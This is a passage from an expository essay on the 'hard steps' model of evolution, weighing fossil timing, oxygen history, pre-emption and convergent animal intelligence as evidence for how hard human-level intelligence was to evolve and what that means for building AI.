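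Hanson interpreted the fossil record differently and estimated seven to nine hard steps, about 0.3 billion years apart. He pointed out that this predicts only about 0.3 billion more years of habitability. If that were the average, the remaining time would reach a billion years in only about 4% of cases, so the usual climate estimates are evidence against his version.

The model is more useful for setting an upper limit on the number of hard steps. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), as Shulman and Bostrom report, Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did, because we are about four-fifths of the way through a 5.5-billion-year window and $0.8^7$ is 0.21. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps. But a 21% chance is not very surprising, and we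 can't distinguish well between similar numbers of steps from a single finishing time. Other published estimates range from a best fit of four to a limit of twelve. With twelve steps, 7% of successful planets would finish this early. With a hundred, only one in five billion would, so we can confidently reject that number.

### The last six million years

We can also calculate how many hard steps are likely to fall within a given stretch of history. Suppose there were five, spread over 4 billion years, and the last has only just happened. The dates of the first four are then random within that period. The 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees make up 0.15% of it, so the chance that at least one of the first four falls there is

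$$1-(1-0.0015)^4 \approx 0.6\%.$$

It is therefore very likely that at most one hard step has happened since the split.

The limit becomes weaker over longer periods. Hanson wrote that the model "strongly suggests" at most one hard step in the last 100 million years. But on the same assumptions there is a 10% chance of two or more, and with the nine steps he favoured the chance is nearly 20%. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago. There is a 45% chance that at least one of the first four steps has happened since then, but only about a 1% chance that three or more have.

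The last hard step may not have been recent, because easy but slow steps may have followed it. Hanson notes that brains have been growing relative to bodies in both birds and mammals since the dinosaurs went extinct. He argues that if large brains were the last hard step, the lucky event must have come before the two groups separated, at least 300 million years ago. He also considers a later step in mammals alone, perhaps some potential for language that became useful only once brains were large enough.

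The model also restricts what a very recent hard step could have been, because each step becomes possible as soon as the previous hard step is complete. A final step that happened in the last 6 million years would therefore usually have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before that. Suppose instead that only an ape could take it, and that suitable apes had existed for 20 million years. With another billion years to go, a hard step would be equally likely to come at any point in those 1.02 billion years, and the chance of it coming in the first 20 million is about 2%. So a very recent hard step is more plausible if many kinds of animal could have taken it than if it was a rare improvement to an ape's brain.

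### Estimating how hard the steps were

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and estimated their number. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, chose the transitions first and estimated how long each would take on average. In their main four-transition example, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life began 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence at roughly the present day.

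They started from a deliberately vague view of each expected waiting time, giving equal probability to every factor of ten between about five minutes, roughly the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria, and $10^{19}$ years. They then updated on the actual waiting times $t_1$ to $t_n$ with the likelihood

$$\frac{\prod_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i}}{P(\text{all steps finish within } T)}.$$

The top is the probability density for those waiting times. Dividing by the bottom corrects for the selection effect.

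As the expected waiting times grow, the numerator and denominator of the likelihood shrink together, so the likelihood levels off at $n!/T^n$ instead of falling to zero. The dates can therefore rule out very short waiting times but not very long ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that without the correction, the calculation would make it almost certain that every transition happens within 100 billion years.

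The table shows the probability they assigned to different chances of intelligence evolving within the window, before and after accounting for the dates.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1%: before | Chance above 1%: after | Chance below 1 in $10^{24}$: before | Chance below 1 in $10^{24}$: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 6% | 32% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 16% | 70% |
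| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 29% | 89% |

They put the number of stars in the observable universe at very roughly $10^{24}$, so the last column is close to the probability that we should expect to be alone in it.

These results depend heavily on the upper limit of $10^{19}$ years for each expected waiting time. The dates eliminate the short waiting times, and the remaining probability is spread over longer ones up to that limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how low the limit would have to be to change their conclusion. With four transitions, for there to be a 50% probability that the chance of intelligence is above 1%, they would have to lower the limit to 10 billion years, which they consider unreasonable.

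An evolutionary transition may take an enormously long time if it needs many features to come together by chance. If it requires $N$ features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and none helps without the others, the chance of getting them all at once is $2^{-N}$. For 100 features, that is about one in $10^{30}$. This could be true of language if it needed a particular combination of genes that were useless separately. But if each small improvement in communication helped the individual who had it, as the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom have argued, selection could have built language gradually and the calculation would not apply. Fossil dates can't settle which is right, so biologists will have to study the mechanisms.

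Other discoveries could change the result more directly. A second, independent origin of a transition would rule out extremely long waiting times for it. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't count it as a hard step. Finding that a transition happened earlier would usually change the result much less. Even if eukaryotes had appeared 3 billion years ago, an expected waiting time of over a trillion years would remain possible. But evidence that life began within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable would be enough to conclude that its origin was not extremely rare.

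They also tried a version in which changes in oxygen and the arrival of land vertebrates held back the later transitions. In that version, the dates suggested faster transitions once conditions were right, but they still gave more than 60% probability to rates at which the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in $10^{12}$. Adopting SIA reversed their conclusion, but they set SIA aside, citing objections much like the presumptuous philosopher problem.

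Red dwarfs offer an independent test of the case for several hard steps. The chance that a planet completes $n$ hard steps is proportional to $T^n$, where $T$ is how long it stays habitable, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is 100,000 times as likely to complete five. Red dwarfs are the smallest and most common stars, and they can last for a trillion years. Shulman and Bostrom cite a survey that found they make up 76% of ordinary stars, against less than 8% for stars like the Sun. If their planets suited complex life as well as the Earth does, nearly all observers would live around red dwarfs, and it would be strange to find ourselves orbiting the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that some other factor makes red dwarf systems at least 10,000 times less habitable. If astronomers found that complex life could flourish there, the case for several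 hard steps would be much weaker.

### Where the model can fail

The model assumes that a completed step stays completed. But an asteroid could wipe out every organism that carried an innovation, and evolution would have to produce it again. Successful planets would then tend to be those where the next step came quickly, before the next disaster. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) finds that if disasters affect complex life more than simple life, hard steps will cluster towards the present. It suggests that the growth in complexity over the last 500 million years may include hard steps that biologists have overlooked.

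This weakens the limit on recent steps. If disasters wipe out the results of the second-to-last step once every 100 million years on average, the chance that the last two steps fall within 6 million years of each other is about 6%, ten times the figure calculated above. Shulman and Bostrom had considered the same objection and thought it less serious. A planet that takes longer is more exposed to disasters, but it also has more opportunities to complete its steps, and they expect the second effect to offset much of the first at plausible disaster rates.

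Dead ends are more troublesome because they may not affect the dates at all. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but only rarely have a design that could ever lead to human-level intelligence. The first design to evolve fills the available niches and shuts out the others. If only one first design in a million was suitable, intelligence would be a million times rarer, yet the history of a successful planet would look the same. Hanson similarly distinguishes steps that evolution can keep attempting from those that must succeed within a short period or not at all. The model includes only the first kind. Our history could include many steps of the second kind, and we could not detect them from timing alone.

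The start and end of the window are also uncertain. If complex life has between 1.0 and 1.9 billion years left, the formula gives between two and five hard steps. Carter said that two would be a better bet than five or six if at least 2 billion years remained. The start is uncertain because large animals need more oxygen than the atmosphere contained for most of the Earth's history. If the window opened only when there was enough oxygen, less than a billion years ago, we are near the middle of a window of about 2 billion years, and one hard step would fit well.

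Carter preferred to treat the rise of oxygen as part of evolution, because bacteria produced the oxygen and later organisms helped it accumulate by burying carbon. Even so, any fixed delay leaves less time for hard steps. With a 5.5-billion-year window and 1.1 billion years left, the formula gives four hard steps. If oxygen had to build up for 2 billion years of that window, the formula gives only about two.

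### One lock or hundreds

Shulman and Bostrom see some encouragement for AI in these results. The dates suggest that the human brain needed only a few improbable innovations, and that ordinary evolution produced the other changes between them. If the brain had needed hundreds of improbable innovations, each of which had to wait for the one before, an engineer would have hundreds of hard problems to solve. But evolution could not have completed so many hard steps with a billion years to spare, even on the planets where it succeeded, without a further absurd coincidence.

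We can learn almost nothing from the dates about how difficult those few steps were. A single final step with a chance of one in $10^{1000}$ would leave the same record as one with a chance of one in a thousand. Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence hypothesis is therefore still consistent with the dates if nearly all of the improbability lies in one or two steps. Having only one hard step would be little help to an engineer who has to repeat that search blindly if that step is extremely improbable.

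But engineers may not have to repeat that step, just as they don't have to reinvent multicellular life. Hanson suggests that the last step may have required a large brain and good hands to appear in the same animal. That could have been very unlikely in nature, but it would be no obstacle to someone writing software.

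## Whether unique evolutionary transitions were improbable at all

Most candidates for hard steps are transitions that seem to have happened only once. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is not at all improbable. By the same reasoning, something that evolved once in 4 billion years looks improbable. In 1986, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler made uniqueness their first test for a hard step.

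Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of humans, six include the eukaryotic cell, five include photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and four include complex multicellular life such as animals. These five candidates seem to fit Carter's model well, because each apparently happened once and the gaps between them are fairly even, averaging 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest.

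Mills and colleagues offer an alternative in which none of the five transitions was hard, though they don't claim to have refuted the model. Some of the transitions may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving, and others may have prevented themselves from happening again. Their dates would then depend mainly on when the Earth became suitable for them.

### Origins that left no trace

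Photosynthetic organelles have evolved from bacteria at least twice, although biologists widely treated the first origin as unique. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a photosynthetic bacterium that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and now supplies it with proteins made from genes in the amoeba's own nucleus. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues point out that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise it as a second origin.

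Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, looked for signs that this has happened often. He compared 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, such as eyes, ears and venom injection. The supposedly unique innovations were significantly older. Live Science reports that most of them are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones appeared much later.

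Vermeij argues that innovations can look unique because evidence of repetition disappears with time. He looked at groups that had each evolved the same fairly recent innovation, such as the shell tooth that some sea snails use in hunting. Between 50 and 75% of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish. Two ancient origins in closely related lineages can also look like one, because so many genetic changes have accumulated since then that biologists can no longer tell the lineages apart.

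We should expect this difference in age if evidence disappears, but it could also arise because very old innovations tend to be more fundamental than recent ones. The genetic code may have been harder to evolve than a tooth on a snail's shell. The number of unique innovations also depends on how narrowly we describe them, since feathers are unique but wings evolved more than once. In UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, Vermeij argues that photosynthesis, seeds and even human language would reappear if life started again, though at different times and in somewhat different forms. To judge difficulty, we need to know whether something with the same function would evolve.

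*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* contrasts Vermeij's result with a study by Conte and colleagues, who found that the longer two lineages have been separate, the less often they evolve the same adaptation through the same genetic changes. Both results could be right, because different genes can produce similar abilities.

How much we can learn from a lineage's uniqueness depends on how likely such lineages were to survive. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated that life could have begun at least ten times, with only one line surviving. Suppose it did begin ten times, and each line independently had a 10% chance of surviving to today. Given that ours survived, the chance that the other nine all died out is $0.9^9$, or 39%. Finding only one line alive would favour a single origin over ten by only about 2.6 to 1. If each line had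 a 50% chance of surviving, the same finding would favour a single origin by 512 to 1.

Human language is too recent for hundreds of millions of years of lost evidence to explain why only one living species has it. Mills and colleagues mention that an earlier industrial species may have lived in the last 540 million years, and argue that its traces might be missing or hard to distinguish from natural ones. Their argument is a reason not to be certain that we are the first such species, but it isn't evidence that there was an earlier one.

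### When the first success prevents a second

A likely transition can also look unique if the first lineage to reach a capability prevents others from reaching or keeping it. This is pre-emption, which biologists often call a priority effect. Darwin suggested in a letter that if new living matter formed today, existing organisms would instantly devour or absorb it.

*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models how this could have happened with phototrophy, the ability to get energy from light. As far as biologists know, phototrophy has evolved twice. One system uses the pigment retinal, held in a single small protein that pumps one proton across a membrane for each particle of light it absorbs. The other uses chlorophyll, and its machinery is at least five times as heavy but typically pumps two to four protons per particle.

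In their model, the chlorophyll system gets more energy from the available light and from each unit of protein when the light is dim, while the retinal system does better on both measures in bright light. The advantage switches at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, less than a twentieth of the strongest light in the model. Any third system would presumably start out crude, so it would lose to one of the established two at every light level.

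The first system did not exclude the second, and Burnetti and colleagues think this is because chlorophyll can power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living material, which retinal can't do. Even a poor chlorophyll system would therefore have had an advantage over an efficient retinal one, and they infer that retinal probably came first.

A fairly easy transition could still have a single origin if the first lineage to make it fills the niche and keeps others from following (pre-emption). Suppose some lineage makes the transition every 10 million years on average, and the first to do so fills the niche in 100,000 years. The chance of a second origin before the niche is full is only about 1%. An extremely hard transition would also have a single origin, so if pre-emption is complete, uniqueness is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1) and isn't evidence for either.

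Burnetti and colleagues have some evidence that phototrophy was easy to evolve, since it evolved twice by very different routes early in the history of life. They suggest that pre-emption might also explain why life and the eukaryotic cell each seem to have originated only once, but in those cases there is no known second origin to show that the transition was easy. The biologists Austin Booth and W. Ford Doolittle called it ecologically naive to think that modern eukaryotes drove their near-eukaryotic relatives to extinction by outcompeting them. Whether humans did this to other hominins is a separate question.

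A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions it needed to get started. *The Cosmic Zoo* calls this "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began when the atmosphere had no oxygen, and photosynthetic organisms later added it. New life may be unable to start on Earth today, even if it started easily back then.

### Waiting for oxygen

Lost origins and pre-emption don't explain why humans arrived so late. Carter found it hard to think of any reason why intelligence would have been greatly delayed if it evolves easily. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can suggest several reasons, the best known of which involves oxygen.

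| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001 to 0.4% | by about 2.2 billion years ago | uncertain, perhaps hundreds of millions of years before or after fossils from 1.67 to 1.63 billion years ago |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1 to 1% | disputed | before 574 million years ago |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | 420 to 400 million years ago | about 300,000 years ago |
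| Industry based on burning fuel | about 88% | 420 to 400 million years ago | the last few centuries |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. It implies that the Earth has been suitable for us for only about the last 9% of its history. On this view, humans evolved at about the time conditions allowed, and Carter's coincidence disappears. Our late arrival need not mean that our evolution required a lucky event, because the environment was unsuitable for most of the 4.5 billion years.

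The figure for animals is much less certain. Researchers grew clusters of yeast cells with no oxygen, 27% of today's level, and 72%. The clusters became significantly larger at the lowest and highest levels but stayed closer to their original size at 27%. A little oxygen may therefore have kept early multicellular organisms small. But the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails, and their descendants could have used these to move oxygenated water through a cluster, which yeast can't do.

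Oxygen alone doesn't explain why humans appeared about 400 million years after there was enough of it. Suppose one random step remained at that point and the Earth stays suitable for another billion years, which makes the window 1.4 billion years long. If the step was extremely hard, then on planets where it happened in the window, it was equally likely to happen at any time. If it was easier, an average wait of about half a billion years fits our date best, but makes that date only 1.3 times as probable as an extremely hard step does. An average wait of 20 million years fits very badly, because the chance of the step then taking at least 400 million years is about one in 500 million.

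So if the window opened with the rise in oxygen, we can hardly tell from the date humans evolved whether the step was very hard or moderately easy. Mills and colleagues would say that other conditions also mattered, such as temperature, nutrients and the ozone layer, and that a combination probably explains the timing better than oxygen alone. Humans also needed a long series of ordinary adaptations, including those that let vertebrates live on land. These could account for much of the 400 million years, but someone would have to show which condition was still missing, say, 100 million years ago.

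The environmental explanation also has to explain why each transition happened only once. If a lack of oxygen was all that prevented a transition, several lineages that were otherwise ready should have made it once oxygen rose. Mills and colleagues accept this and return to the other two mechanisms, suggesting that the additional origins died out or that the first lineage quickly filled the niche. Each part of this account is plausible, but at least two parts must hold for every unique transition that low oxygen delayed.

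### Was the Earth lucky instead?

If the environment became suitable for intelligent life only late in Earth's history, the improbability may just move from evolution to the planet. Carter asked why evolution should take about as long as the Sun allows, and the same question applies to the build-up of oxygen. Even if oxygen typically takes far longer to build up than planets stay habitable, or never does, observers will still find themselves on a planet where it built up in time.

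Mills and colleagues acknowledge that if the Earth's increases in oxygen were unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model with "geologic" hard steps would survive. On some planets, volcanic gases and rocks might use up oxygen as fast as organisms produced it. A planet's mass, composition or distance from its star might determine from the start whether oxygen could ever build up.

There are reasons to think that the Earth was likely to build up oxygen in its air. Once photosynthesis began to release oxygen, it may have accumulated within about 100,000 years, or it may have taken hundreds of millions of years while the planet's interior cooled and its crust changed. In some computer models, the later increases also follow from the ordinary cycling of chemicals, without any special trigger. These models are evidence that a planet like the Earth would probably become rich in oxygen, but we can't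 learn from them how many inhabited planets are like the Earth.

If the unlikely part was getting an oxygen-rich atmosphere, intelligence could be rare in the universe and still fairly easy to evolve once large animals could breathe. This matters for AI because engineers don't need to reproduce the atmosphere. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one success in $10^{1000}$ planets with life combines both kinds of difficulty, because a planet that never got enough oxygen would count as a failure to evolve intelligence.

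### Codes that need a reader

Other researchers argue that some unique transitions were improbable because of what they required. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* describes some innovations as "Black Swan" events that happened only once because they needed many factors. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose a more specific obstacle. They consider the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language the hardest transitions, and note that the five candidates in Mills and colleagues' paper don't explicitly include either.

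Genes specify proteins in a code in which each group of three chemical letters stands for an amino acid or a stop. Reading the code takes complicated molecular machinery, but the instructions for building the machinery are themselves in the code. Prokopenko and colleagues call a transition an algorithmic bottleneck if it requires a symbolic code, something to interpret it, and a loop in which the code helps to specify or maintain its own interpreter. If $C$ is the code and $I$ the interpreter, then $I=f(C)$ and $C=g(I)$, so a stable system must satisfy

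$$C^*=g(f(C^*)).$$

In words, the code must produce an interpreter that keeps the same code going.

Prokopenko and colleagues see a similar loop in language. Words are useful only if other people interpret them in the same way, and a community maintains its shared interpretations largely by talking and teaching. They use models from game theory, including the Stag Hunt, to explain why such a system may be hard to start. Suppose two hunters who cooperate get 4 units of meat each, a hunter who works alone always gets 3, and a hunter who tries to cooperate but whose partner doesn't turn up gets nothing. Cooperating is the better choice only if the partner turns up more than three-quarters of the time. A new signal has the same problem, because the first user gains nothing if nobody understands it.

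They conjecture that both transitions had to pass through a "saddle", a state that attracts a population from some directions and repels it in others. A population might develop a partly shared code, then lose it through small errors or cheating. For the genetic code, life based on other chemistry might also become so well adapted that it could no longer change. The code would then have to appear early or not at all, so its early appearance on Earth would not show that it was easy to evolve.

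But a circular dependency isn't necessarily unlikely to evolve. A crude code and a crude reader can improve together, and Prokopenko and colleagues describe rudimentary versions that could have come first. The threshold in the Stag Hunt also assumes that partners meet at random. If relatives live together, an individual with a new habit will often meet others who share it, so the habit can spread while it is still rare in the whole population. We can't infer the probability of getting past a saddle from its existence alone, because that probability depends on details of early cells and early human groups that nobody knows well.

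For human-level intelligence, the argument suggests that clever animals could be common while language and science are rare. Honeybees can tell other bees where to find food with a waggle dance, but they can't negate a message, put one message inside another or leave a lasting record. Prokopenko and colleagues distinguish being capable of language from being likely to evolve one naturally. They don't conclude that other apes lack the capacity, but suggest that a species well adapted to a different way of communicating may be unlikely to change.

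They also expect a shared language to stabilise and expand rapidly once it is reliable enough, which would make the transition improbable and sudden. AI developers wouldn't necessarily face the same obstacle, because they train language models on text in languages that people already share, so no population of machines has to develop a shared code from scratch.

### What could separate the explanations

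Nothing yet known about Earth's history distinguishes between these explanations. They all allow for a single surviving lineage, and more than one fits the dates. Fossils might help. Some eukaryote-like fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic (2.5 to 0.54 billion years ago) are difficult to classify, and Mills and colleagues suggest that many of them may come from separate mergers of bacteria with other microbes. Showing this would be strong evidence that the eukaryotic cell was not a fluke, but a fossil's shape alone may not reveal its ancestry.

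Other planets would be better evidence because a sample of them can include planets where these transitions never happened as well as planets where they did. Mills and colleagues predict what telescopes should find on broadly Earth-like planets.

| If this is true | Astronomers should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life was hard | Few planets with signs of life |
| Life was easy, but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was hard | Many planets with life, but few with oxygen-rich air |
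| None of the biological or geological steps up to oxygen-rich air was hard | Many planets at every stage, with more oxygen on older ones |
| There were no hard steps at all, including the last ones to technology | Signs of technology on many sufficiently old planets |

A small sample could be informative. If astronomers found 20 inhabited planets as old as the Earth and none had oxygen-rich air, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such planets develop it, assuming they could detect life equally well with and without oxygen. Finding oxygen-rich air on most of them would be strong evidence against the Earth's being a lucky exception.

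Evidence about oxygen on other planets would not settle whether language or human-level intelligence was hard to evolve, because a planet can have plenty of oxygen without either. Signs of technology would help, but astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky in limited ways, so finding none is weak evidence. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest comparing how efficiently human languages and animal signals encode information. A sharp gap would support the idea of a language threshold, though it wouldn't show how unlikely our ancestors were to cross it.

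## What intelligence in other animals shows about difficulty

Language like ours seems to have evolved only once, but several animals only distantly related to us use tools, remember where they hid food and solve unfamiliar problems. Their intelligence is better evidence about difficulty than our own, because we could exist even if octopuses, for example, had never become intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for convergent evolution, the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. It counts as evidence even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which gives our own existence little or no weight as evidence.

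Finding one case of a trait is strong evidence against the view that it is extremely hard to evolve, but only weak evidence against the view that it is moderately hard. For example, we would be 100 times as likely to find echolocation on Earth, as we have in bats, if it evolved on every planet with observers than if it evolved on only 1% of them. We would be only twice as likely to find it as we would if it evolved on half of them.

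Toothed whales evolved echolocation separately from bats. If every origin were an independent accident and 1% of planets had at least one, only about one planet in 20,000 would have two or more. The whales would then make the evidence against rarity 200 times stronger, assuming that echolocation normally evolves more than once if it is common. But perhaps 1% of planets have some feature that makes echolocation easy to evolve, and it evolves repeatedly on all of them. In that case, the whales add no evidence against rarity beyond what the bats already provide.

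This problem is more serious for intelligence. Every observer lives on a planet with whatever features intelligence needed to evolve. If the same features also make clever octopuses likely, we should expect to find them however rare such planets are, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Octopuses are evidence against Hard Intelligence only to the extent that the chance factors behind their intelligence were independent of those behind ours.

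Most animal lineages never became clever, but a planet will have clever animals if even one lineage does. If 30 lineages each have a one-in-30 chance of evolving octopus-like intelligence, at least one will do so on 64% of planets. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance, the figure is only 3%.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom rely mainly on three groups, which separated from our own line at very different times.

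| Group | Last common ancestor with humans | Its likely nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | extremely simple, in a tiny wormlike animal |
| Crows and ravens | 300 to 320 million years ago | a small vertebrate brain in a lizardlike animal, without a neocortex |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | a small mammalian brain that already had a neocortex |

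The neocortex is the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, which does much of the work of perception and reasoning.

The wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses also gave rise to earthworms and nematodes, so its traits alone were not enough to make octopuses clever. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let untrained octopuses watch a trained one attack either a red ball or a white one. When the watchers were alone with both balls, they mostly attacked the one they had seen attacked, although they got no reward for it. They may only have learned which ball to notice, which is simpler than copying. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) mentions that wild octopuses also carry shells to use later as shields. This may be a sign of planning, because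 a shell is only a burden until the octopus needs it.

In the best-known experiment on crows, a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. When Alex Weir and colleagues, who reported this in 2002, gave her more straight wire, she succeeded in nine trials out of ten. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs, so she may have been applying an existing habit to a new material.

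In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton ran a better-controlled experiment on western scrub jays, members of the crow family. Each jay hid food, either alone or while another jay watched, and later had a chance to move it in private. Jays that had stolen from other birds moved food to new hiding places if another jay had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen did not, even though they had seen other birds hide food. This suggests that the experienced thieves used what they knew about stealing to protect their own food.

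In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss tested three elephants with a large mirror. They painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other, to check whether the animals were reacting to the feel or smell of the paint. One elephant repeatedly touched the white cross, which she could see only in the mirror. The other two didn't. Plotnik and other colleagues later gave pairs of elephants a table of food that moved only if both pulled on a rope at the same time. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with non-human great apes, based on their tool use, sense of number, empathy and performance with mirrors.

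*Intelligence in Corvids and Apes* (Seed, Emery and Clayton, 2009) adds dolphins, hyenas and members of the dog family to the candidates. Among invertebrates, *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* adds honeybees, dragonflies and jumping spiders. These animals' abilities vary widely, and none of them does science, but it would be a strange coincidence for all these lineages to have evolved such abilities if the odds for each were one in $10^{1000}$.

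### How birds built a similar brain

Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Yet birds have no neocortex. Much of the equivalent work happens in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, where neurons form clusters without neat layers.

In the 1960s, Harvey Karten traced the connections in this region of the bird brain and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the two regions grow from different parts of the developing brain, and concluded that they had evolved separately. The dispute matters here because a circuit that crows and apes both inherited could have arisen just once, by luck.

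Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. The pallium, which all vertebrates have, is the upper part of the forebrain, and amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles. All three species have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

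To find out when each part of the circuit forms, researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that dividing cells take up, marking the neurons formed at that time. The neurons that receive input are the first to form in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse circuit combine information, while the last to form in the same part of the chick's brain are not in the circuit. The neocortex also grows from the top of the embryonic pallium, whereas the bird region grows from a lower part that in mammals produces mostly the amygdala and the area that handles smell. Geckos have two such circuits, one that forms in the mammalian order and one that forms in the bird order.

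Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar design. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles and reached a compatible result. Outside the hippocampus, the excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, had diverged between the groups.

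But both studies found that most inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, had changed little. The remaining study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, by Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues, used machine learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active, and found that these were also very similar in the inhibitory neurons of different animal groups. Birds and mammals therefore evolved similar circuits partly from new kinds of cell and partly from cells they had both inherited.

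Specialists still disagree about what to call this. The neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's view. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) still describes the correspondence between parts of the pallium in different vertebrates as long debated.

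The 2025 studies are also evidence about circuits rather than intelligence, since chickens have the same sensory circuits as other birds but aren't known for planning. Another part of the bird forebrain, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is more directly relevant to intelligence. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, it works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and is essential for executive functions such as planning and self-control.

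### What the common ancestor already had

Eyes are the standard example of why independent origins should be counted cautiously. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ so much in structure that biologists treat them as having evolved separately. But all of them detect light with opsins, a single family of proteins, and develop with the help of shared regulatory genes such as PAX6. Their common ancestor already had these components. If getting them took extraordinary luck, dozens of lineages with eyes would all have benefited from the same lucky event.

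Shulman and Bostrom think something similar could be true of intelligence. Some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor's cells or genes may have been essential for both octopuses and apes to become clever, without making the worm itself any cleverer. In one version, which Shulman describes, the ancestor's nervous system happened to have a design that was easy to extend. Observers would then often find that some of their distant relatives had also made good use of it.

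A simple calculation shows how much this possibility weakens the evidence. Suppose you begin with equal confidence in four views:

- No stage in the evolution of intelligence was extremely improbable.
- The common ancestor with octopuses already had some extremely lucky feature.
- Each lineage needed extreme luck to get from that ancestor to crow-like cognition.
- Getting from crow-like cognition to human intelligence took extreme luck.

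You therefore give a 75% probability to intelligence being hard to evolve. The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants nearly rules out the view that each lineage needed its own extreme luck, but has little effect on the other three views. Those three now have a probability of about one third each, so the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve falls only to about 67%. Someone who had put most of their confidence in the extreme-luck view would lower their estimate much more.

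The origin of the nervous system is an obvious step where luck could have gone unnoticed. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the nervous system evolved only once, but comb jellies may have evolved theirs separately. If so, neurons were probably not a fluke. But a second origin would not show that a second design could have led to intelligence, because comb jellies never evolved a central brain.

Hidden luck in the evolution of neurons would matter to engineers only if their machines need the feature that luck produced. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well but might still leave out something subtle. Artificial neural networks leave out nearly everything about living cells, so what they can already do evidently doesn't depend on any hidden feature of neurons, at least when the networks can learn from human work.

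### Did they all need the same asteroid?

Separate lineages can also share a lucky event that happened long after they split. Older studies of fossil skulls suggested that brains grew little relative to bodies while dinosaurs dominated the land, then grew in many groups after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs had been keeping other animals from becoming clever, then the intelligence of apes, elephants and perhaps crows all depended on the asteroid that caused the extinction, and they would count as one case instead of three.

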